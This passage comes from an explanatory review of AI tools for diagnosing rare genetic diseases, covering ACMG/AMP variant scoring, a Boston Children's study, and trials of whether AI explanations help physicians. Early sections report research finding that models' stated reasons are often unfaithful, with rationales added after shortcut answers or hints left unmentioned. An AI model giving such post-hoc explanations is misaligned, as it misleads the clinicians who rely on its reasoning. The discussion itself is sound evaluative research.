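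This may also explain why, oddly, the concepts behind correct answers were necessary less often (21.2%) than those behind wrong answers (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and add the reasons afterwards. But easy questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so removing one changes little. Wrong answers may also be unstable and change after almost any edit. In the newborn's case, GPT-4o-mini gave a different answer to one of three rewordings that kept the clinical facts the same.

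The test would be more informative if it measured how far the model's confidence fell after each removal, not just whether the answer changed. The models were mostly small or old, and they answered multiple-choice questions, presumably few of which were about rare diseases. The 23.3% is therefore weak evidence about the reasons a current model would give for a rare diagnosis. It is still a good reason not to assume that a cited symptom made a difference, especially since symptoms did worst of all the types of concept in the study, at 19.2%.

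A better-controlled approach is to write pairs of cases in which one detail ought to change the diagnosis. In one pair from *MedEinst* (2026), the symptoms and family history are the same, but one patient has previously had a collapsed lung and the other a blood clot in a leg vein. A model that gives both the same diagnosis has overlooked the detail that matters, whatever reasons it gives. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly distinguishes the ability to cite facts that support an answer from the ability to identify a realistic change that would make another answer better, since a model may have the first without the second.

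Researchers disagree about how to interpret tests with planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites one paper arguing that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and another arguing that the measured rate depends on the software used to judge whether the reasons mention it. The first argument has some merit, since any short explanation leaves things out. But a geneticist would want to know that the words "query Kabuki" had influenced the answer, even if the other reasons did too.

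The way some models are trained to explain their diagnoses is another reason for caution. RaDaR learned from explanations that DeepSeek-R1 had written for the training cases. When DeepSeek-R1 got a case wrong, Chen and colleagues gave it the correct diagnosis and had it write a new explanation. The new explanation reads as though it leads to the diagnosis, even though DeepSeek-R1 already had the diagnosis. In a second stage of training, the team favoured explanations that ended in the correct disease. This training probably makes RaDaR more accurate, and physicians who used RaDaR in a randomised trial diagnosed more cases correctly, but the training does not reward explanations for being faithful.

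Different models also give different reasons for the same patient. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared how a group of language models judged whether patients might have a rare disease. The models' explanations followed about six distinct lines of reasoning per case, and any two models shared a line of reasoning in fewer than a quarter of cases. The explanations may still be faithful, because the models may have relied on different findings. The team used this disagreement by building a system that learns how to combine several models' answers. With the information available at a first visit, the system ranked the correct disease first in 65.5% of 8,567 cases, compared with 57.1% for GPT-5 alone.

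None of these experiments tested whether a model's reasons were faithful when it diagnosed a rare disease from a full medical record. In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) looked for studies that had tested clinical reasoning by removing parts of the reasoning or the input. They found only one, which used multiple-choice questions. Most other tests of medical reasoning compare a model's reasons with a physician's. Close agreement shows that the reasons are plausible, and perhaps medically sound, but not that they are faithful.

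## Checking an AI suggestion before it becomes a diagnosis

Suppose a model ranks Kabuki syndrome first among the two-year-old girl's possible diagnoses and gives its reasons, with references. The geneticist can check the suggestion in part by examining the girl again and reading the literature, but for most genetic diseases the decisive evidence is a variant that a laboratory has classified and confirmed.

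### Examining the patient again

People with Kabuki syndrome often have raised pads on their fingertips, which most people lose before birth. A photograph of the girl's face can't show them, so finding them would give the geneticist new evidence for the syndrome. Noticing the arched eyebrows again adds little, because the software has already used them. She should look just as hard for features that don't fit the syndrome, and correct any wrong HPO terms entered into the tool.

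A finding that Kabuki syndrome can't explain may mean that the girl has a different disease, or a second one. In OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), researchers at the hospital describe giving a language model 20 cases they had already solved. Its diagnosis matched theirs in 19. When they looked into the twentieth, they found that the patient had two genetic conditions and that the model had caught both, while they had been looking at only one.

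The geneticist should also read the references, mainly to check whether each paper describes the girl's own variant or only the same gene. *Evidence Aggregator* (Twede and Conard, 2025) describes an AI tool that gathers published research on a candidate gene, so that analysts spend less time searching and taking notes. If the model cites ClinVar, the public database where laboratories post their classifications of variants, the geneticist should check how many laboratories agree. A "pathogenic" label there is often one laboratory's opinion, because 78% of the more than 4 million variants in the database have a classification from only one laboratory (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026, *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*).

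### Choosing a test that could prove the suggestion wrong

Noonan syndrome and 22q11.2 deletion syndrome can both look like Kabuki syndrome in a small, floppy child. A heart scan is a poor way to distinguish them because heart defects are common in all three, though the girl may need one anyway to check her heart. A test for the missing piece of chromosome 22 is much better, because finding the deletion would give her features another explanation. Exome sequencing is also a good choice because it could find a harmful variant in a Noonan gene instead of in *KMT2D*.

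A normal exome wouldn't rule out Kabuki syndrome. Sequencing misses some variants, and in some patients nobody finds a causal variant. The geneticist could then order a methylation test, which looks at chemical marks on the DNA. Kabuki syndrome usually leaves a characteristic pattern of these marks, so the suggestion would become much weaker if the girl's DNA didn't show that pattern.

If the variant came from research data, an accredited laboratory has to confirm it before anyone tells the family. In the United States, the laboratory must be certified under CLIA, the federal rules for tests on patients. The repeat test catches swapped samples and sequencing errors. It can't show whether the variant causes disease, which is assessed using the ACMG/AMP criteria.

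### How laboratories classify a variant

*Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz et al., 2015) sets out the criteria of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). Laboratories use them to classify each variant as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. Each criterion assigns a strength to one kind of evidence. For example, if a child with the disease has a variant that neither parent has, that is strong evidence that the variant is pathogenic, provided the laboratory has confirmed who the parents are.

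The 2015 rules use set combinations of evidence strengths, such as one strong and one moderate criterion for "likely pathogenic". In *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines*, Tavtigian, Harrison and colleagues (2020) replaced these combinations with points that a geneticist can add. This works because the points are proportional to the logarithm of the odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds that the variant causes disease by about 2.08. Laner (2026) gives the odds for each strength of evidence in a talk on the system.

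| Strength of evidence | Points | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 |

Evidence that a variant is harmless gets negative points. A total of 10 or more classifies a variant as pathogenic, 6 to 9 as likely pathogenic, and 0 to 5 as uncertain. The boundaries below zero vary. Laner puts "benign" at −4 or lower, while *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants* requires −7 or lower and still treats −1 as uncertain.

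Suppose the girl's exome shows a changed letter in *KMT2D* that nobody has reported before. Neither parent has it (strong, 4 points), it is absent from general-population databases (supporting, 1 point), and a computer program predicts that it damages the protein (moderate, 2 points). The total is 7, so the variant is likely pathogenic. Without the prediction, the total would be 5 and the variant would be of uncertain significance. The 2015 recipes lead to the same two classifications.

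The system starts every variant at a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Seven points multiply the odds by about 168, which gives 18.7 to 1, or 95%. Five points multiply them by 39, which gives 81%. The cut-off for "likely pathogenic" is 90%, so the girl's variant reaches that class only when the computer prediction is counted. A geneticist who receives a report of a likely pathogenic variant can ask the laboratory which criteria it used, remove the computer prediction, and see whether the class changes.

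Even a pathogenic variant isn't a diagnosis by itself. If a disease needs two faulty copies of a gene and the girl has one, she is a carrier and doesn't have the disease. The disease also has to explain her features. Guidelines from the UK's association of clinical genomic scientists (ACGS, 2024) include a section on integrating clinical and scientific data for this purpose.

### The revised standard is still a draft

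ACMG, AMP, ClinGen and one other organisation are writing version 4.0, which will replace the 2015 criteria. ClinGen is a US consortium that sets standards for evidence about genes and variants. The new version keeps the five classes and includes a points system, according to ACMG (2025).

Version 4.0 was not ready for clinical use in the summer of 2026. ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) records that a third round of testing began on July 14, and it lists no final release through July 24. ClinGen labels the standard a draft and warns that its pilot calculator is not for clinical use. A physician reading a laboratory report should therefore expect it to use the 2015 criteria, usually with later refinements.

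In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues had expert laboratories try an earlier draft of the standards on 30 variants. Each variant got about 26 classifications, all based on the same evidence. For 28 of the 30, more than 90% of classifications agreed on whether the variant was harmful, harmless or uncertain. Agreement was lowest for a deletion that should have scored 7, the same total as the girl's variant. Sixteen experts called it likely pathogenic and ten called it uncertain, so careful people can evidently disagree about a variant near the boundary even when they have the same evidence.

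One pilot variant scored 8 points on predicted data alone, enough to be classed as "likely pathogenic". All 25 experts who classified it arrived at that class, though two said they disagreed with it. If the final version still allows this, computer predictions and the errors in them will matter more than they do now.

### When a prediction counts as evidence

Programs that predict a variant's effect mostly deal with missense variants, which swap one building block of a protein for another. AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, gives each possible swap a score between 0 and 1. popEVE, which a team led from Harvard Medical School published in 2025, combines evolutionary data with human population data so that scores can be compared between genes. An AlphaMissense score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of disease, and neither program converts its scores into ACMG/AMP points.

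To convert a score into points, researchers run the program on variants that experts have already classified. Suppose 260 of 1,000 disease-causing variants and 60 of 1,000 harmless ones score between 0.8 and 0.9. A score in that range then has a likelihood ratio of 4.33, which makes it moderate evidence, worth 2 points. The researchers first have to remove any variants the program was trained on, because including them would inflate the ratio.

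The 2015 criteria let predictions count only as supporting evidence. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, calibrated a set of programs in roughly this way for ClinGen and found that some scores justify a stronger rating. The difference matters a lot for uncertain variants. Supporting evidence adds one point, which makes an uncertain variant likely pathogenic only if it already has 5, while evidence worth two points is enough for a variant with 4. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* tested the program on 1,141 uncertain variants that had no computational evidence, and counted its predictions only as supporting evidence.

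Thresholds that work across all genes may be wrong for a particular one. *An integrated, scaled approach to resolve TSC2 variants of uncertain significance* therefore sets AlphaMissense thresholds specifically for *TSC2*, one of the two genes behind tuberous sclerosis, which causes growths in the brain, skin and other organs. It combines them with laboratory measurements of what each variant does to the protein. Most rare disease genes have too few classified variants for gene-specific thresholds. popEVE could be useful for these genes because its scores are comparable between genes, but a laboratory would still have to calibrate the scores before giving them points.

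### Counting the same finding twice

Suppose the laboratory has no calibrated predictor, and the girl's variant stays at 5 points. The geneticist notices that Exomiser ranked *KMT2D* first, which seems worth at least a point as supporting evidence. One point would bring the total to 6, enough to classify the variant as likely pathogenic.

But Exomiser ranked the gene first partly because the variant is rare, and the laboratory has already given a point for that. The ranking also includes an uncalibrated prediction of how damaging the variant is, and recent versions include Exomiser's own estimate under the ACMG/AMP criteria. The sixth point therefore mostly repeats evidence that was already counted. The probability is still about 81%, but the report would imply at least 90%.

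The girl's features can be counted twice in the same way. A laboratory may give points when a patient's features are specific to one gene's disease, and *Reassessment of variants of uncertain significance in tumor suppressor genes* applies newer ClinGen guidance on how much such features should count. If the laboratory gives points for her eyebrows, fingertips and low muscle tone, a high score from a program that matched her HPO terms adds no new evidence. Agreement between two AI tools can also add no evidence if both used the same list of terms.

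An AI's ranking is still a good reason to look at a variant. Nearly all the variants in an exome are harmless, so the 10% starting probability makes sense only for a variant picked out for a reason. The ranking can be that reason, and there is no need to give it points as well.

Some overlaps are harder to see. AlphaMissense and popEVE were both trained partly on how common variants are in the population, so a prediction from either one overlaps with the point for rarity. Predictions also overlap with the criterion for hotspots, which are parts of a protein where harmful variants cluster. *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification*, a study of a gene for the heart rhythm disorder Brugada syndrome, caps the combined score for predictions and hotspots at 4 points, the value of strong evidence. Without the cap, a strong prediction and a moderate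 hotspot would add up to 6 points, enough to classify the variant as likely pathogenic before anyone had considered evidence from a patient.

### 376 unsolved cases at Boston Children's Hospital

A study in *NEJM AI* followed AI suggestions through all these checks. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI gave 376 unsolved cases to o3 Deep Research, a 2025 OpenAI model that searches the literature and writes a report. Physicians confirmed 18 diagnoses, or 4.8% of the cases, according to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026).

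For each case, the model received the patient's HPO terms, age and gender, and sometimes a clinician's notes or a descriptive diagnosis. It also received a table listing each variant's rarity, predicted effect on the protein and ClinVar classification, and how clearly the sequencer had read it in each family member. Most cases included both parents. A patient's full table has about 500,000 rows, so the team first filtered out common variants, leaving 1,000 to 10,000. The prompt asked for the most plausible genetic explanation and the evidence for it.

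The researchers developed the prompt on cases they had already solved. The model found the right gene and variant twice in a row in 48 of 51 mixed cases, and the right diagnosis twice in a row in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. The model's average rating of its own confidence was 85.6 for consistently right answers and 42.1 for wrong or unknown ones. OpenAI warns that these scores were not calibrated probabilities, but the reviewers used them to decide which candidates to focus on.

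At least two members of the team reviewed each candidate under the ACMG/AMP criteria and settled disagreements by consensus. A candidate counted as a diagnosis only after the reviewers had classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a CLIA-certified laboratory had confirmed it, and the clinical team had given the family the result. This strict definition makes the 18 diagnoses much more reliable than a benchmark score. However, the reviewers could see the model's confidence, which may have led them to dismiss some correct candidates with low scores.

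| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |

The 13.3% is based on two patients, and the true share could be from about 2% to 40%. Many of the children who died suddenly may not have had a single-gene disease, so the low figure for this group doesn't necessarily mean the model did badly.

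One of the four neuromuscular patients, Kyra, first showed weakness in a karate class at age nine. By 13 she was using a wheelchair and a ventilator. A genetic counselor called her about a week before her 28th birthday to tell her she had a form of myofibrillar myopathy, a muscle disease, caused by a variant in *HSPB8*.

In one of the psychosis cases, the model proposed a 22q11.2 deletion that wasn't listed in the table. It connected a run of poorly read variants on chromosome 22 with the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems. Genome sequencing confirmed the deletion. An analyst might easily have discarded those variants, because such variants are usually errors.

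### How much the model added

Someone outside the research team had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but they were missing from the team's records. These seven serve as a blind test of the model because the researchers didn't know the answers, but the patients already had a diagnosis. The other 11 make up 2.9% of the cases.

In several cases, ClinVar or a similar database already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so a much simpler program that regularly checked stored variants against these databases could presumably have flagged it. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 18 diagnoses needed a language model, or how many a geneticist would have made by reopening the same files. OpenAI notes that other studies of heavily reviewed cases also report single-digit gains.

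The published accounts don't say how many leads failed. Alan Beggs, who directs the hospital's Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research, said at the OpenAI event that the model usually suggested between two and about six variants per case, and that sometimes none was right. For 376 cases, that would be roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates, or 40 to 125 for each diagnosis. The prompt asked for only one cause, and if the reviewers had considered just one candidate per case, there would have been about 21 for each diagnosis. Some candidates are still unresolved. The model linked a patient's vitiligo, a loss of skin colour, to a deletion in the gene *S1PR1*, and the team is now studying this hypothesis about a new cause of disease in the laboratory. It isn't one of the 18 diagnoses.

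There is also no breakdown of why the others failed. Suyash Shringarpure, a statistical geneticist at OpenAI who worked on the study, said that while the team was developing the prompt, the model made some of the same mistakes as human analysts, such as trusting a variant that the sequencer had read too few times. The team added warnings about such errors, and the share of solved cases that the model got right rose to 80–90%. OpenAI also mentions plausible explanations that turn out to be wrong on closer inspection, and these probably take the most time to deal with. Catherine Brownstein, another of the researchers, described spending several hours on a variant before realising that it couldn't be the cause, even without a model's explanation supporting it.

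The researchers told ABC News, in *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026), that the model helped specialists sift through a case in about six to ten minutes. That figure seems to cover the model's time but not the experts' review. OpenAI says that the study did not measure clinician effort, time saved or the work that false leads caused. Ten minutes per review is a guess, but if two people each spent that long on every one of 750 to 2,250 candidates, the total would be 250 to 750 hours, or 14 to 42 hours per diagnosis. That might still compare well with the years Brownstein spent on a single family. The hospital plans to measure false positives and clinician effort next, Spichak reports.

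Other software produces fewer leads. Microsoft describes Talos, an open-source program that rechecks stored genomes as knowledge grows. In nearly 1,100 patients, it recovered 90% of the diagnoses it was designed to find and flagged an average of 1.3 variants per patient. The comparison isn't quite fair, because earlier analysis had already failed to diagnose the Boston patients. A hospital with few geneticists might still prefer to run something like Talos on every stored genome and keep the language model for the cases that remain undiagnosed.

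The other 358 cases could still have a genetic cause, because the team didn't systematically look for large rearrangements, repeated stretches of DNA, or variants present in only some of a patient's cells. Newer models may also do better than o3, which was far from the best available by the time the study appeared.

### When the variant is uncertain

If the girl's *KMT2D* variant stays at 5 points, the laboratory will report a variant of uncertain significance. Mighton and colleagues, writing for ACMG, cite a rate of about 33% for such results in reports from multi-gene tests. Patients from groups that geneticists have studied less get these results more often, because there is less data to show which of their variants are harmless.

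"Uncertain" covers every probability from 10% to 90%, so the geneticist needs to know where in that range a variant lies. Some laboratories already divide the class into low, middle and high, and version 4.0 will define these bands by points. In the pilot, variants with 4 or 5 points counted as high and those with 0 or 1 as low. Mighton and colleagues suggest following up the high ones first when resources are limited.

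The geneticist should not treat the syndrome as confirmed just because the variant fits the AI's suggestion. When laboratories reclassify uncertain variants, 75% to 95% move toward benign. The share is probably lower for a variant with 5 points, but the AI's suggestion does not change the evidence about the variant, however strongly it is worded. An AI's written case for Kabuki syndrome can make an uncertain result seem to confirm the diagnosis, especially if the model was given that result and its argument relies on it.

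She can look for the missing point. The girl's parents have already been tested, so the methylation test is the obvious next step. If her DNA has the Kabuki pattern, the laboratory may be able to reclassify the variant. For other diseases, useful evidence might be an enzyme level, a test of whether the variant disrupts the gene's messenger RNA, or a check of whether affected relatives have the variant and healthy ones don't. Mighton and colleagues encourage laboratories to name in the report the follow-up that is likely to change the classification, and to ask the clinician to send back the results. They also want laboratories to share uncertain variants in ClinVar, because a second patient with the same variant and features may settle the classification years later.

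Meanwhile, the girl can get help with feeding and speech, and have a heart scan, without a confirmed diagnosis. Decisions that depend on the variant, such as testing a future pregnancy for it, are much harder to justify at 81%.

### When no test can confirm the disease

Some rare diseases, such as Behçet's disease, have no confirmatory test. Behçet's causes mouth and genital ulcers and eye inflammation. Physicians diagnose it from a pattern of features, using published criteria, after ruling out infections and other inflammatory diseases that can look similar. Tuberous sclerosis has a genetic test, but a patient with two of its major features usually qualifies for the diagnosis even if the test is negative.

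In these diseases the AI and the physician rely on the same evidence. If a model suggests Behçet's disease because a patient has ulcers and eye inflammation, and the physician then finds that these features meet the criteria, she hasn't independently confirmed the suggestion. The AI was useful because it brought up a disease she might not have considered. After that, the diagnosis depends on whether each feature is really there. She can ask an eye specialist to confirm the inflammation, test the ulcers for herpes, and look for Crohn's disease, which can cause both features.

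She can also wait, if the patient's condition allows it. A disease that comes and goes will usually show more of its features over time, and any that appear after the model's suggestion are evidence the model didn't have. Until then, she can record the diagnosis as clinical or provisional, along with the features that support it and the diseases she has excluded, so that the next physician doesn't mistake it for a laboratory-confirmed one.

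## Whether explanations improve physicians' accuracy and trust

When physicians do better with an AI tool, the improvement may come from the tool's suggestion or from the explanation attached to it. To find out which, researchers have to give physicians the same suggestions with and without the explanation. Many studies instead compare physicians who have an AI tool with physicians who have none, which measures the tool's overall effect but can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the suggestion.

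*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a saliency map. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, respectively. The prediction added 5.2 percentage points and the saliency map only 0.8, which was not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last figures would combine these effects into a 6-point gain for "explainable AI". The trial with 31 geneticists also measured the two effects separately, using photographs of faces, and saliency maps didn't improve accuracy there either.

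### RaDaR compared with an internet search

The main trial in rare diseases compared using AI with not using it. Chen and colleagues recruited physicians through social media in January 2026 to test RaDaR, their language model that reads clinical notes. They randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, and 76 completed the trial. The physicians worked in paediatrics, internal medicine or neurology, and half had at most four years' experience.

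Each physician diagnosed five real patients with rare diseases from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, using notes that the researchers had cut off before the diagnosis or any decisive test appeared. The physicians first answered from their own knowledge. Then 40 answered again with an internet search but no language model, and 36 with an internet search and RaDaR.

| | Internet search | Internet search and RaDaR |
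|---|---|---|
| Correct without help | 11.50% | 13.33% |
| Correct with help | 28.00% | 49.44% |
| Minutes per case | 3.69 | 3.82 |
| Helpfulness rating, out of 5 | 3.36 | 4.19 |
| High confidence among wrong diagnoses | 27.1% | 65.9% |

RaDaR raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 32) and took almost no extra time. The scorers didn't know who had used it, though they counted closely related diagnoses as correct. Dropouts don't explain the gain. If the researchers assigned 42 physicians to each group, as planned, six left the RaDaR group and two left the other. Even if those six had got every case wrong and those two had got every case right, accuracy would still have been 42% in the RaDaR group and 31% in the other.

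RaDaR reduced the share of cases with a wrong diagnosis from 72% (144 of 200) in the other group to 51% (91 of 180) in the RaDaR group. But it raised the share of cases in which physicians were highly confident in a wrong diagnosis from about 20% (39 of 200) to 33% (60 of 180). This increase is worrying because a physician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one.

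Chen and colleagues also measured the gap between each physician's confidence, rated from 0 to 1, and the result, scored 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The average gap was 0.48 with RaDaR and 0.39 without it. A physician who always chose 0.5 would have had a gap of 0.5, so the RaDaR group's ratings were hardly more informative than that.

These results don't show what effect RaDaR's explanations had, because no group saw the names of the diseases without the model's reasoning. The reasoning may have persuaded physicians to accept wrong diagnoses. The name of a disease may also have been enough, because a physician who searches for it will find a description that matches at least some of the patient's symptoms. A third group that saw only RaDaR's list of diseases would have helped to separate these possibilities.

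The trial also can't show whether RaDaR helps some physicians much more than others. Scores in the RaDaR group had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 23 percentage points. With five cases each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 22 points even if every physician had the same probability of getting each case right. The benefit did not differ significantly by experience or specialty, but with groups this small, a real difference could easily go undetected.

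### Three versions of GPT-4's answer

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the explanation's effect. In late 2025, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 patients, giving 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their own answers.

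In one study, 24 randomly assigned radiologists worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from an early 2024 version of GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Difference from the single diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
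| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | +2.5 points (not significant) | −2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (significant) | +7.2 points (significant) |

The 12.2-point difference is between AI plus reasoning and no AI. The estimated effect of the reasoning itself is 7.2 points, which is much less certain (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, this difference was about the same size but no longer statistically significant (P = 0.081).

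The list of five did 2.5 points worse than the single diagnosis, a gap well within the uncertainty for groups this small. The difference was also not significant among specialists reading cases in their own field (P = 0.129).

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also got better advice. Reasoning step by step changed some of GPT-4's diagnoses, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One patient was a 59-year-old woman with masses in her liver and in an eye that had been blind for years. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread. When it listed five possible diagnoses instead, it put metastatic carcinoma first and didn't include melanoma. A radiologist who did better with the reasoning in this case may just have copied a better answer.

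One extra correct case out of 20 could raise the radiologists' average by up to 5 points, which is most of the 7.2. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage with a statistical model that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the single diagnosis. They also looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. It also leaves out the cases where the formats gave different advice, as a fair test of the explanation must.

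Compared with a single diagnosis, step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 apparently made radiologists neither more sceptical of wrong diagnoses nor much more willing to accept correct ones. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the single diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, they followed about 91% with the reasoning and 90% with the single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think that reading the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes, but this comparison gives little support for that.

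The list differed most from the other formats. Radiologists who saw it followed its first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time when that suggestion was wrong, though these percentages come from only seven cases. The researchers suggest that physicians can mistake five named diseases for a complete set of possibilities and stop thinking of others. This is a concern for rare disease tools because they usually produce a ranked list.

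The "single diagnosis" sometimes included a brief reason and averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step version. The study therefore partly compares short explanations with long ones. It gives some evidence that detailed reasoning helps, but the 12.2 points do not measure the benefit of giving an explanation over giving none.

### Skin diagnoses by physicians and lay people

*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, suggests the opposite for physicians. Orson Xu of Columbia University led the study, which had nearly 800 participants. Lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while primary care physicians had the harder task of suggesting which skin diseases a photograph might show.

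The team compared four kinds of AI output. One gave only a prediction and the model's confidence. Each of the other three also included similar images, a heat map or a written explanation from a language model.

The physicians did best with the prediction alone, according to Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Of the three kinds of explanation, the written one improved their accuracy least. This ranking can't establish that explanations make physicians worse, because the prediction alone would come first a quarter of the time even if all four formats worked equally well. Neither Zewe nor the university's own account, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports the size of the gap or whether it was statistically significant. At most, these accounts support the conclusion that explanations gave the physicians no visible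 advantage in accuracy.

The radiology study seems to contradict this, since written reasoning worked best there. This may be partly because GPT-4 both diagnosed the radiology patients and explained its diagnoses, so asking for more reasoning also changed the diagnosis. In the skin study, the language model explained another model's prediction. Such an explanation can change how convincing a prediction is, but can't make it more accurate.

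Written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong, the largest change in both directions. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. If the lay figures are percentage points, the AI would have to be right about 62% of the time for the gains to balance the losses.

Medical students did the same task as the physicians and deferred more to wrong advice. Xu interprets this to mean that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat the explanation as part of the evidence. This fits the results, though physicians and students differ in other ways too. Physicians still deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, particularly if it came with a written explanation.

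The participants who deferred most to the AI were those who had been least accurate without it. Good advice would help them most, but they are also the least able to tell when the advice is wrong. An average across all participants can therefore hide the fact that an explanation helps one physician and misleads another.

### What the review of 51 studies counts

In a review, Ud Din and colleagues searched for research up to November 2025 in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Explanations improved trust in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it, and had a positive effect on decisions in 23 of the 34 that measured them. Such results can be combined only if the studies addressed the same question.

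The review's baseline for decisions could be either AI without an explanation or no AI at all, so its figure of 23 out of 34 doesn't show how often explanations improved decisions. For example, the review cites the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, but reports elsewhere that the saliency map added no significant benefit over the AI's prediction alone.

The review article doesn't report how many of its 51 studies isolated the effect of the explanation, but at most 31 could have, because the other 20 had no formal comparison. Only 12 were controlled experiments in which clinicians made diagnoses under different conditions. Another 10 combined such tasks with interviews, and four took place in or near real clinical care.

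The same breakdown casts doubt on some of the 34 decision results. Those 26 studies and the four specialist technical ones, which used methods such as eye tracking, can account for at most 30 of them. At least four must come from studies that the review itself classifies as opinion surveys or as visual checks by one to three experts. Such studies can show whether clinicians think an explanation would improve their decisions, but not whether it does.

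The review describes a few studies that separated the explanation from the prediction, with less encouraging results than the totals. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate when researchers added coloured saliency maps to AI predictions. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and lowered accuracy compared with the simplest AI output. Including the studies of neurosurgeons and geneticists, that makes four studies with 110 clinicians, and none found a significant gain in accuracy from adding the explanation. These studies aren't a random sample and mostly tested some kind of map, but they are better evidence on this question than the 23 out of 34.

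Another reason not to rely too much on the totals is that they may include a misread study. Ud Din and colleagues say that a study of a facial phenotyping tool with 31 clinical geneticists found high satisfaction with saliency-based explanations. This appears to be the trial by Sümer and colleagues, in which the geneticists rated the saliency maps poorly. One misread study would not change the overall picture much, but a count of positive results is reliable only if each study was read correctly.

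Most of the studies were also small, with ten clinicians or fewer in 33 of the 51. The reviewers rated 31 at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. Counting studies gives one with five clinicians the same weight as one with 97, and small studies with disappointing results may go unpublished.

Other kinds of explanation may work better than heat maps. In one study with 16 readers, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with a design that showed similar cases. Ten radiologists reading prostate scans rated heat maps poorly and complained that the maps marked the wrong places. In another study, seven radiologists reported better understanding and scored scans more accurately with explanations based on named medical concepts. The last two results fit the idea that a named feature is easier to check than a red area on a heat map, but they come from separate studies with 17 radiologists in total.

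The largest study in the review compared heat maps with counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to change to alter the prediction. Its 118 participants understood and trusted the counterfactual images more. The reviewers acknowledge that these participants were not medical experts, so the study shows little about what would help a geneticist.

In real clinical work, an explanation may have no effect. When 45 emergency physicians read chest X-rays for COVID-19 with an accurate model and heat maps, they didn't change their diagnoses, but another study, at three centres, found that diagnosis improved. Laboratory results don't seem to predict very well what will happen on a ward.

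### When more trust is a benefit

The evidence that explanations increase trust is stronger than the evidence that they increase accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a study in which 116 clinicians diagnosed skin images without AI, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis and its explanation. The explanation named the signs of melanoma that the system had detected and outlined them on the image. Trust and confidence both rose significantly compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, according to the abstract. However, the explanations always came last, so some of the rise could have come from clinicians growing used to the system.

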